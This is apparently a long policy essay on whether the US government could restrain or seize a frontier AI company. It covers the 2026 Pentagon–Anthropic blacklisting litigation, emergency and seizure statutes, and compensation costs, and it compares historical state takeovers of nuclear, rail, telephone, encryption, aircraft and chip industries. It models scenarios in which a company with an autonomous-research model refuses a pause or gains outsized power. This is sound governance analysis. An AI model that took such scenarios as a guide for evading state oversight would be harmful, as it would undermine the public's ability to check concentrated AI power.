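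Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here". By the end of that week, the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and several other departments had suspended or blocked it.

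Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing government contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on large cloud companies for computing power. If these companies had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them.

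Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign adversaries would tamper with military computer systems. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them through the supplier's products. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He gains no power over other agencies, or over a contractor's business outside those systems.

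Lin ruled on 27 August that Hegseth had broken this law. By then the government had conceded that it had made procedural errors and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing them, and had punished the company without first giving it a hearing. She also struck down Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its own AI supplier.

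The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, but the agency can act first if it finds an urgent threat to national security, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The supplier then has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The court upheld Anthropic's exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation.

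Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The appeals court's worry is compatible with that finding, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks could refuse one during a battle without the company intervening. The judges disagreed more about how far to trust the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war.

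On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

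Negotiations have settled less than the lawsuits. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had resolved its differences with the administration, but a day later Michael replied that the designation still stood (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By then the Pentagon had not gotten Anthropic to lift either restriction and was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

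The government's purchasing power is therefore a poor way to stop a runaway company. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, but the company kept its models and went on training new ones. The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic might have stopped it, but that was one of the measures Lin found unlawful.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies to threats that come largely from abroad. Once the president declares a national emergency over such a threat, he can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. He does not need anyone's consent beforehand. Congress can end the emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto that resolution.

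The Treasury has already used this act to stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it seems a more natural way to restrict remote access than export law. However, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. A model's answers, and perhaps the model itself, could qualify, and Legion argued this in its complaint. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the legal basis for this approach even weaker than the one Commerce relied on. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to read the act broadly, ruling in February 2026 that it does not authorize tariffs.

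The act is even less useful for nationalization. It permits confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in or supported the attack. The government could not use it to confiscate an American company's data centres, even in a serious emergency.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop an inventor from disclosing an invention if someone applies for a patent on it. Defence agencies review sensitive applications, and if one of them decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, or longer during a war or national emergency, and officials can renew it. Inventors can go to prison for up to two years if they break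 the order, and can claim compensation for losses it causes them.

An AI company can largely avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents. Developers generally protect weights and training methods as trade secrets instead. If a company filed for a patent on a faster way to train models, a secrecy order could stop it from publishing or licensing the method, but would not give officials the model. Secrecy might even suit a company that wanted to hide its lead from competitors.

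### The steel mills

The main precedent on whether a president can seize a company without Congress's permission is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

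Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Two statutes allowed seizures at the time, but the government admitted that Truman had not met their conditions, and called one statute's procedure "much too cumbersome". In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle labour disputes, but decided against it.

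Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and described three situations:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a court will strike the action down only if the federal government as a whole lacks the power to take it.
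2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. This is a "zone of twilight" in which the president and Congress may share authority, and the outcome depends on events more than on legal theory.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. He also rejected the argument that being commander in chief of the armed forces makes the president commander of the country's industries.

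### An order to seize an AI company

Suppose a company reveals a model that can do AI research without people, and the company refuses a request to pause. The president declares an emergency and orders the commerce secretary to take over the company's data centres and model weights, without asking Congress.

The company would argue that the order belongs in Jackson's third category, because Congress let the requisition power in the Defense Production Act lapse and has attached conditions to the seizure powers that remain. For example, a clause from the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill a military order, but only for goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for nuclear weapons work. A chatbot with millions of customers fits that description poorly. The president's lawyers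 would argue for the second category, since Congress wrote none of these laws with AI in mind.

The government would have one helpful precedent. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran although no statute expressly allowed it. The Court reasoned that Congress had passed related laws and had long tolerated similar settlements. There is no comparable history of presidents seizing technology companies, so the AI company would probably win. But judges can give a president's claims about national security a good deal of weight, as the appeals court's deference to Hegseth shows.

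A victory in court might also come too late. Truman held the mills for 55 days, and when he lost, the owners got them back in working order. In the same time, officials could copy an AI company's weights and use the model. A judge could order them to delete their copies, but might find it very hard to check that they had.

An act of Congress would move the same seizure into Jackson's first category, and the company would have few arguments left against the takeover itself. It could object that the law singled it out for punishment, which the Constitution forbids. But the Supreme Court upheld a law that took custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, even though it applied to him alone, and a purchase at full price would not look much like punishment. The president's difficulty would be getting the law through Congress in time. In the worked example of timing, waiting nine months for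 legislation made the state five months late.

### The bill

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a listed company, the share price is a natural starting point. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The offer price of $83 implied about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The same article puts OpenAI's latest target valuation for itself at $1.25 trillion.

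The table compares these values with total federal spending, which was about $7 trillion in fiscal year 2025. It includes an illustrative 30 percent premium because buyers of whole companies often pay more than the market price.

| What the government takes | Approximate value | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | 21% |
| Anthropic at its first closing price | $1.75 trillion | 25% |
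| Anthropic at its first closing price plus 30% | $2.3 trillion | 33% |
| Anthropic at its first closing price and OpenAI at its target valuation | $3 trillion | 43% |

Paying $1.75 trillion in one year would roughly double the federal deficit, which was about $1.8 trillion in 2025. The government could borrow the money, which would cost about $79 billion a year at an illustrative interest rate of 4.5 percent, and it would own a valuable company in return. Congress could therefore afford the purchase if it wanted it badly enough, but no president could fit it into an existing budget. Cheng and Katzke's doubts about the cost of buying the largest technology companies now apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as well.

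A visible capability jump could make the purchase more expensive, because investors would bid up the company's shares. Fear of a takeover might push the price back down, but courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the expected taking.

The government would still owe compensation if it took only a developer's weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The compensation could be large, since the weights may account for much of the developer's value. But the government does not usually have to compensate owners when regulation makes their business less profitable. Anthropic lost sales because of the 19-day outage of Fable 5, but the Treasury did not have to buy any of the company. This gives officials a strong financial reason to prefer licences and access rules to ownership.

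### People can leave

The government could take the shares, the computers and the weights if it paid compensation, but the staff could still resign. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts don't order people to carry out employment contracts. The Defense Production Act's power to compel contracts also excludes employment contracts. Officials could forbid departing researchers to reveal classified work, but could not make them continue it. Truman had an easier task when he seized the steel mills, because the steelworkers were willing to keep working while the government held them.

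A government that lost the researchers would still have a working model. Lin found that a deployed Claude model does not degrade or change on its own, but that Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The government could therefore keep using the seized model while other companies developed better ones. The researchers may gradually lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work.

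Paying the owners in full could make resignations more likely. Many employees of AI companies are also shareholders, and a buyout at the market price would leave some of them rich enough never to work again.

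## What do earlier state takeovers of technology show?

The US government has taken over private industries before, usually in wartime, and has returned nearly all of them. People who expect a state takeover of AI cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and sometimes the railroads and telephones of the First World War. Doubters cite encryption software, military aircraft and computer chips, which stayed in private hands although the military badly wanted them.

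### The Manhattan Project and its contractors

The Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, under General Leslie Groves, but private companies did most of the work. Many of them joined reluctantly, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014). Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium, and its president agreed only after a call from President Roosevelt. Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer for producing gunpowder in the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and left all the patents to the government. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up a division, Kellex, to design a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which Union Carbide ran. Contractors also built and managed the workers' towns, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. The government did not take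 ownership of any of these companies.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's own records to show that it had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944, less than two years after it had existed mostly on paper. Because workers kept leaving, the project hired about 610,000 people in all by the end of 1946. Among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, turnover averaged 20 percent a month. The government could not keep its workers even during a world war, but it could replace them because most were builders and plant operators. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most. Aschenbrenner's AI project would depend on a few hundred researchers, who would be much harder to replace than construction workers.

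Most of the money also went to industrial plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, with 84 percent going to Oak Ridge and Hanford and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. The state had to pay because no company in 1942 would have risked so much on a weapon that might not work and that only the government could buy. Barnett and Scher estimate that the project took about half a percent of GDP in its peak year, which would be roughly $150 billion in today's economy. AI companies already spend more than that on equipment each year, so the state does not have to pay for frontier AI.

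The government could also gain control of the supply of raw material. Ore from one mine in the Belgian Congo contained up to 65 percent uranium, compared with 0.02 percent for Canadian ore. The mine's director had shipped about 1,250 tonnes of it to Staten Island, where it sat in a warehouse because officials showed no interest. The day after Groves took over the project, one of his officers met the director and bought all the stored ore, along with another 3,000 tons from the mine.

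### A state monopoly, and a way out of it

Congress made the wartime arrangement permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, no matter who had produced it, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Universities and companies could keep smaller research facilities, an exemption that resembles today's proposals to regulate only the largest AI training runs.

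The Act controlled knowledge as strictly as material. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons or fissionable material unless the commission decided that publication was safe. A physicist who worked out such data without seeing a government document could break the law by sharing it. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face life in prison or execution. Congress also revoked existing patents on atomic weapons and the production of fissionable material, and required inventors to report new discoveries to the commission.

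When Congress nationalized the atomic industry in 1946, owners were entitled to just compensation, but there was little private property to pay for, because the government had financed the plants and contractors such as DuPont had given up their patents. A takeover of Anthropic or OpenAI would displace shareholders, customers and lenders who had no equivalent in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act also kept a role for private companies by letting the Atomic Energy Commission hire contractors to run its plants. Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge until 1984.

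The complete monopoly lasted eight years. The 1946 Act required the commission to report to the president whenever a civilian use of atomic energy became practical, so Congress had expected to revisit the monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let the commission license private companies to use nuclear materials and to build and run power plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The government kept owning the reactor fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

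Congress could loosen its control of nuclear power stations while keeping control of bombs because the two are different objects and inspectors can measure how far a company has enriched its uranium. AI has no equally clear dividing line, since a model that helps a bank fix its software can also help an attacker.

### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The railroads are a better precedent for taking over an operating business. In 1917 they could not handle wartime traffic, and freight piled up. President Wilson proclaimed federal control on 26 December, using a power that Congress had included in an army spending law the year before, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration*. In *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson said that private managers had tried to run the lines as one system but had met "insuperable obstacles".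 He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

The government controlled the railroads but left them under private ownership, as EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* notes, and in effect rented them. In March 1918 Congress guaranteed investors a yearly payment equal to the railroads' average net operating income over the previous three years, according to Claussen's *Railroad Administration, U.S.* It also promised to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

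After the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress for another five years of government control of the railroads, but Congress did not grant the extension. The owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months. Settling the accounts took much longer, and the agency that had run the lines lasted until 1939.

Renting an AI company would cost the government much less than buying Anthropic for $1.75 trillion. But the 1918 formula would be hard to reuse because it based rent on past income, which suits a mature business with steady profits. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable early in the year. Their rent under the formula would have been zero, and a court would almost certainly have ordered the government to pay more.

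### The telephones, 1918 to 1919

Wilson's postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had wanted the government to control the country's telephone and telegraph lines since 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how little support he had for a permanent takeover. A bill for one died in committee in 1918. Congress agreed only when supporters presented the takeover as a temporary emergency measure and Wilson backed it. The emergency bill reached the House on 27 June, and the only witnesses at its hearing on 2 July were three officials widely known to want permanent control. The government took over the lines on 31 July, 34 days after the bill reached the House. The worked example of timing allowed nine months for Congress to pass a law, which may be far too long for a country at war.

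The war gave the government an opportunity for this takeover more than a reason. Railroads needed the telegraph to run their trains, but Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) finds that neither this nor any other specific wartime need clearly justified taking over every telephone system. The government kept the lines until the summer after the fighting ended in November 1918, and some officials hoped to keep them for good. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a document in the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, values the Bell system's physical property at about $1.2 billion and treats the expected cost of a purchase as the public's main objection to permanent government ownership.

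Burleson raised charges, which made government control unpopular. Janson and Yoo also emphasize that the telephone network was hard for officials to manage because it needed heavy investment and its technology was changing quickly. AI would be hard to manage for the same reasons. A year's delay in buying chips or adopting a new training method could leave a state-run developer well behind.

The takeover also strengthened AT&T, the industry's largest company. AT&T had lost about half the market to smaller competitors by 1907, and a 1913 settlement with the government stopped it from buying direct competitors. Burleson reversed this policy and encouraged telephone companies to merge. Janson and Yoo consider him more responsible than AT&T's own president for the return of the company's monopoly. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a forceful state intervention similarly leaves the leading developer without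 competitors.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The security agencies tried hard to control encryption and largely failed. Until the 1970s, the NSA and its foreign counterparts did most of the advanced work on codes. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published ways for people to exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1978, the US government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

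Export law gave officials more control, because it treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short keys. The browser maker Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a researcher in France broke a message encrypted with the export version in eight days, mostly with idle office computers.

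The rules worked even less well against free software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which gave anyone with a computer strong encryption for email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. Printed books were exempt from the rules, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

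Officials also tried to influence which encryption Americans used at home. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble ordinary telephone calls, and the government feared that its wiretaps would stop working. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed. Clipper encrypted calls strongly, but each chip had a built-in key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen to the calls.

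At the start of a call, a Clipper chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, in a form that only the government could unlock. The chip at the other end would not work unless the block passed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, then make a call encrypted by Clipper without giving the police a usable key. Weak demand was a worse problem for Clipper. The administration never made it compulsory, foreign buyers had no reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap, and hardly anyone outside government bought one.

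The government loosened the export rules more gradually. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way to recover the keys. Technology companies argued that foreign competitors would sell the encryption they could not export. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review, without requiring them to give the government a key.

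The US government kept some access to private communications. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme that spent about $250 million a year covertly influencing commercial products so that the agency could read what they encrypted. A government that loses a public fight over a technology may still secretly get part of what it wanted.

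The encryption dispute is a good precedent for AI models whose weights anyone can download, because officials cannot recall the copies, just as they could not find every copy of PGP. It is a poor precedent for companies that keep the weights of their best models private, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because officials know where their offices are and the companies work hard to prevent anyone else from obtaining the weights.

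### Aircraft and chips

The United States usually gets its weapons by contracting with private companies. The Pentagon decides what a new fighter must do, pays for most of its development and buys most of the planes, and the government can forbid sales abroad. Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 in a Texas factory that the Air Force owns, but the company belongs to private shareholders.

The government stayed with this model even in the Second World War. It paid for most of the new aircraft factories and leased them to manufacturers, and it took direct control of private plants only in unusual cases. When a strike stopped work at North American Aviation's plant in California in June 1941, President Roosevelt sent in the army, which gave the plant back about three weeks later.

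Contracting has not kept the defence industry competitive. When defence budgets fell in the 1990s, the Pentagon encouraged its suppliers to merge, and the number of large aerospace and defence contractors dropped from 51 to 5. A state can therefore help concentrate an industry as its main customer, without owning any of it.

Bell Labs, a private laboratory, invented the transistor in 1947 and showed it to the military before announcing it the next year. Officers could have asked for secrecy but chose not to, and Bell later licensed the technology widely. When companies put whole circuits on a single chip around 1960, their first large customers were missile and space programmes. The government bought almost all American integrated circuits in 1962, at an average price of about $50 each. By 1968 the average price had fallen to about $2.30, and the military's share of purchases had fallen to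 37 percent.

As commercial buyers came to dominate the chip market, the Pentagon lost much of its influence over what chipmakers designed. It still got excellent chips, and the U.S. government could still restrict exports, first to the Soviet bloc and more recently to China. The government did not own part of a leading chipmaker until it took a stake in Intel in 2025.

Frontier AI companies depend even less on military orders than chipmakers did in 1968. Grogan puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, and even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, it would have been about 2 percent of that revenue. Anthropic went public eight months after losing the Pentagon as a customer, a loss Lockheed Martin could hardly survive.

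### The cases compared

The table compares frontier AI with the six precedents. "Control" means a state monopoly for nuclear technology and, unless otherwise noted in the entry, direct state management for the others.

| | Nuclear technology | Railroads | Telephones | Encryption | Military aircraft | Semiconductors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did control begin in wartime? | Yes, and it continued in peacetime | Yes | Yes | No, the dispute took place in peacetime | Brief plant seizures around the Second World War | No takeover | No takeover; peacetime rivalry with China |
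| Who paid for development? | The state | Mostly private investors | Private investors | The state at first, then universities and companies | Mostly the state | Companies, with the state as first big customer | Mostly private investors |
| Was there a consumer market? | No, until nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it grew with the internet | No, though the makers also sold airliners | Small at first, then huge | Yes, a very large one |
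| Was there a scarce physical input to guard? | Yes, uranium and plutonium | Yes, the track and trains | Yes, the lines and exchanges | No | Yes, specialized factories | Yes, specialized factories | Yes for training, which needs advanced chips; much less for running a copied model |
| How easily did the knowledge spread? | Slowly, though the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 | It was already common | It was already common | Very easily | Slowly | Quickly, through licences and staff who changed jobs | Easily; rivals catch up within months |
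| How long did control last? | 8 years for civilian power; permanent for weapons | 26 months | 12 months | None; strict export limits ended in 2000 | Weeks | None; export controls continue | None; the June 2026 directive lasted 18 days |

State ownership has been more common than the American cases suggest. Janson and Yoo note that governments generally owned the telephone system in every major country except the United States, and Britain nationalized its system in 1911, in peacetime. The table may therefore be a fair guide to what the US government would do, but a poor guide to what the Chinese or even the French government would do.

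### Does the state always win?

Grogan makes a much bolder historical claim, that every "dual-use technology that materially alters the calculus of state power" has come under government authority "in national security applications". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and he concludes that AI will follow them. If he is right, a private company could not realistically dominate through AI.

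Whether his claim is true depends on what he means by authority. The state has a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but his evidence about the internet is that the government runs classified networks separate from the public one. That shows only that the government controls its own computers. If this counts as authority, the claim is true of almost anything an army uses and has no bearing on what private companies may do with the same technology.

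A more useful question is whether officials can stop an unwilling company. They can in nuclear technology and in space launch, where an American company needs a licence for each launch. They partly can in telecommunications, where the government can insist on wiretaps and withhold radio licences, but they can't in encryption. Grogan concedes that the government "ultimately lost the Crypto Wars", but argues that it first established the principle that the state must have access to the technology even when private parties hold it. This is hard to reconcile with the rules of January 2000, which let companies sell products that neither the company nor the government could unlock.

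Grogan's choice of examples is another weakness. He selects technologies that changed state power, but people tend to notice such technologies because governments fought over them. His list leaves out the transistor, which transformed missiles and codebreaking but was never classified because the military decided against it. It also leaves out genetic engineering. In 1974 scientists themselves paused some gene-splicing experiments because they feared making dangerous organisms. The federal safety rules that followed in 1976 applied only to federally funded research, and Congress considered extending them to private companies but never did.

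Grogan also claims that no private company has ever been allowed to govern a dual-use technology on its own terms. SpaceX came close in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to switch on its Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Elon Musk refused, so Ukraine could not use the service in the attack. The Pentagon responded the next year by signing a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave it more say over the service while SpaceX still owned the satellites.

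Some of Grogan's own evidence about AI supports the same conclusion. He reports that OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, restrictions much like those Anthropic had wanted. He takes this as proof that officials objected to Anthropic and not to the restrictions. But it also means that the government signed an agreement in which a private developer limited military use. Grogan's claim is reasonable if it means that states insist on some control over what their own forces rely on, but it does not support the prediction that a state will stop a runaway company.

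Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, reaches a more limited conclusion from aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She finds that the state comes to depend on companies for the best technology and, as the technology matures, tries to stop companies and researchers from passing it to foreign adversaries. She predicted that American AI companies would face growing pressure to serve national defence, that some would sell to the state willingly, and that officials would use tools such as export controls. OpenAI's agreement and the June 2026 directive both fit these predictions. They are better evidence for her account than the historical cases, because she made the predictions seven years earlier.

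### What went with outright control

In these cases, almost every American takeover of an operating business came after a war had begun. The exception was the aircraft plant taken over in 1941, during the military build-up to a war. None of these takeovers lasted more than 26 months. The steel mills, which the Supreme Court returned to their owners in 1952, fit the same pattern. An emergency helped officials overcome objections that had defeated them in peacetime, but once it ended, owners and voters had a reason to demand the property back.

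The railroads and telephones were also fairly easy to take over because most of their value lay in fixed equipment. Trains could keep running on the same tracks, and the government had to coordinate a service that already existed. A frontier AI company has to keep inventing, so a government that seized one would depend on researchers who could resign.

Lasting control appeared only in the nuclear case, where the state had paid for the technology, no consumers depended on it and the essential material was scarce. Because these conditions occurred together, six cases cannot show which mattered most. The state also paid for most of the development of military aircraft, which consumers did not buy, yet it relied on contracts instead of taking lasting control. This suggests that the first two conditions were not enough. The nuclear case differed mainly in that a single bomb could destroy a city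 and officials could prevent anyone from making one by controlling the material.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Barnett and Scher note that frontier training takes many thousands of them, which makes it hard to hide, though they warn that this could change. A government that controlled the chips could prevent anyone from training a new frontier model without its approval, but it could not contain a model that had already leaked. It would also be starting later than Groves did. He bought uranium when hardly anyone else wanted it, whereas private companies around the world already own advanced chips and use them to run their businesses.

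The precedents suggest that in peacetime governments would use contracts, licences and export controls to manage a technology like frontier AI, which has private investors and a large consumer market. Washington used roughly this mixture in 2026. A capability jump could still lead it to intervene further if officials came to see a model as they saw the atomic bomb, as too destructive for anyone else to possess. No earlier case shows how officials would treat such a technology if millions of people already used it at work.

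War would make a takeover much more likely. One might begin over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. American data centres would then hold equipment that nobody could replace for years. A president could argue, as Wilson did for the railroads, that the government should run the data centres as a single system.

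## Would a visible jump make rival states mobilize?

Other governments might respond to an American company that pulled far ahead, even if the US government did nothing. A rival state could try to catch up, cut off the company's supplies, steal its models, sabotage its data centres or threaten force.

### What a company could withstand alone

Of the ways rival states might respond, trying to catch up is the one a company could best counter on its own, by working faster and keeping its methods secret. But it can't stop a foreign government from spending money or hiring the company's former staff.

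An AI company would have more trouble if a rival state cut off its supplies. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that for many of the steps in making advanced chips, only one to three companies can do the work. By comparison, each item of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An AI company can stockpile chips, but only a government can bargain with a state that controls a bottleneck. In October 2025 China announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. It suspended them weeks later, after President Trump negotiated with Xi Jinping.

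AI companies would also struggle to prevent theft on their own. The research organization RAND grades their security on a scale of one to five. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level three, and that companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies to keep out a hostile state. Companies also have no way to intercept missiles if a state attacks them.

When a company needs this much protection, the officials who supply guards and intelligence can demand a say over its models in return. A foreign threat could therefore restrain the company even if the rival never acted on it. But frightened officials might instead help their leading company race, as the president does in *AI 2027*. Foreign competition also protects foreigners more than the company's own country. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would stop an American chief executive from dominating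 China, but not necessarily from taking power in Washington.

### From Hiroshima to the first Soviet bomb

The Soviet government knew about the American atomic bomb project for years before Hiroshima but did not make its own small programme a priority. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which suggested that they were working on a bomb. The government restarted uranium research that autumn and in 1943 put Igor Kurchatov in charge of a new laboratory, which still had fewer than a hundred staff a year later. Soviet spies were sending excellent information, and in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the design of the plutonium bomb to them.

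On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee to run the Soviet atomic programme, with power to draw on the whole economy. The Soviet science budget roughly tripled in 1946. By 1950 the CIA estimated that the programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, because prisoners did much of the construction and planners set the prices.

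The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the Soviet Union managed with poorer deposits at home, in Czechoslovakia and in eastern Germany. It also seized about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved a year. Its first reactor started in December 1946, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. Less than two months earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

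The Soviet Union, a poor country that had just fought a ruinous war, ended the American nuclear monopoly in four years with the help of a stolen design. But four years is much longer than the six-month lead in the worked example of timing. The United States had about 170 atomic bombs by 1949, and American restraint, as well as the size of the Soviet army, kept the monopoly from becoming world domination.

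### After Sputnik

Sputnik is a better test of whether a state reacts to a capability that has hurt nobody. The Soviet Union launched the 84-kilogram satellite on 4 October 1957, and it could do little except transmit a radio signal. Americans worried more about the rocket, because a rocket that could reach orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across the world. President Eisenhower said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had seen spy-plane photographs of Soviet missile sites, but Congress and the press hadn't, and they were alarmed. The alarm grew in December, when an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad.

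Before Sputnik, the United States already had most of what it needed to launch a satellite. It had announced a satellite programme in 1955 and was developing long-range missiles. The army had a rocket that could probably have reached orbit in 1956 if officials had allowed it. A version of that rocket launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, 119 days after Sputnik.

New agencies followed quickly. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958, and NASA opened that October with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency. NASA's annual spending grew from about $145 million in 1959 to $5.9 billion in 1966. In September 1958 Congress also approved roughly $1 billion, spread over several years, for education in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million in 1958 to $134 million in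 1959.

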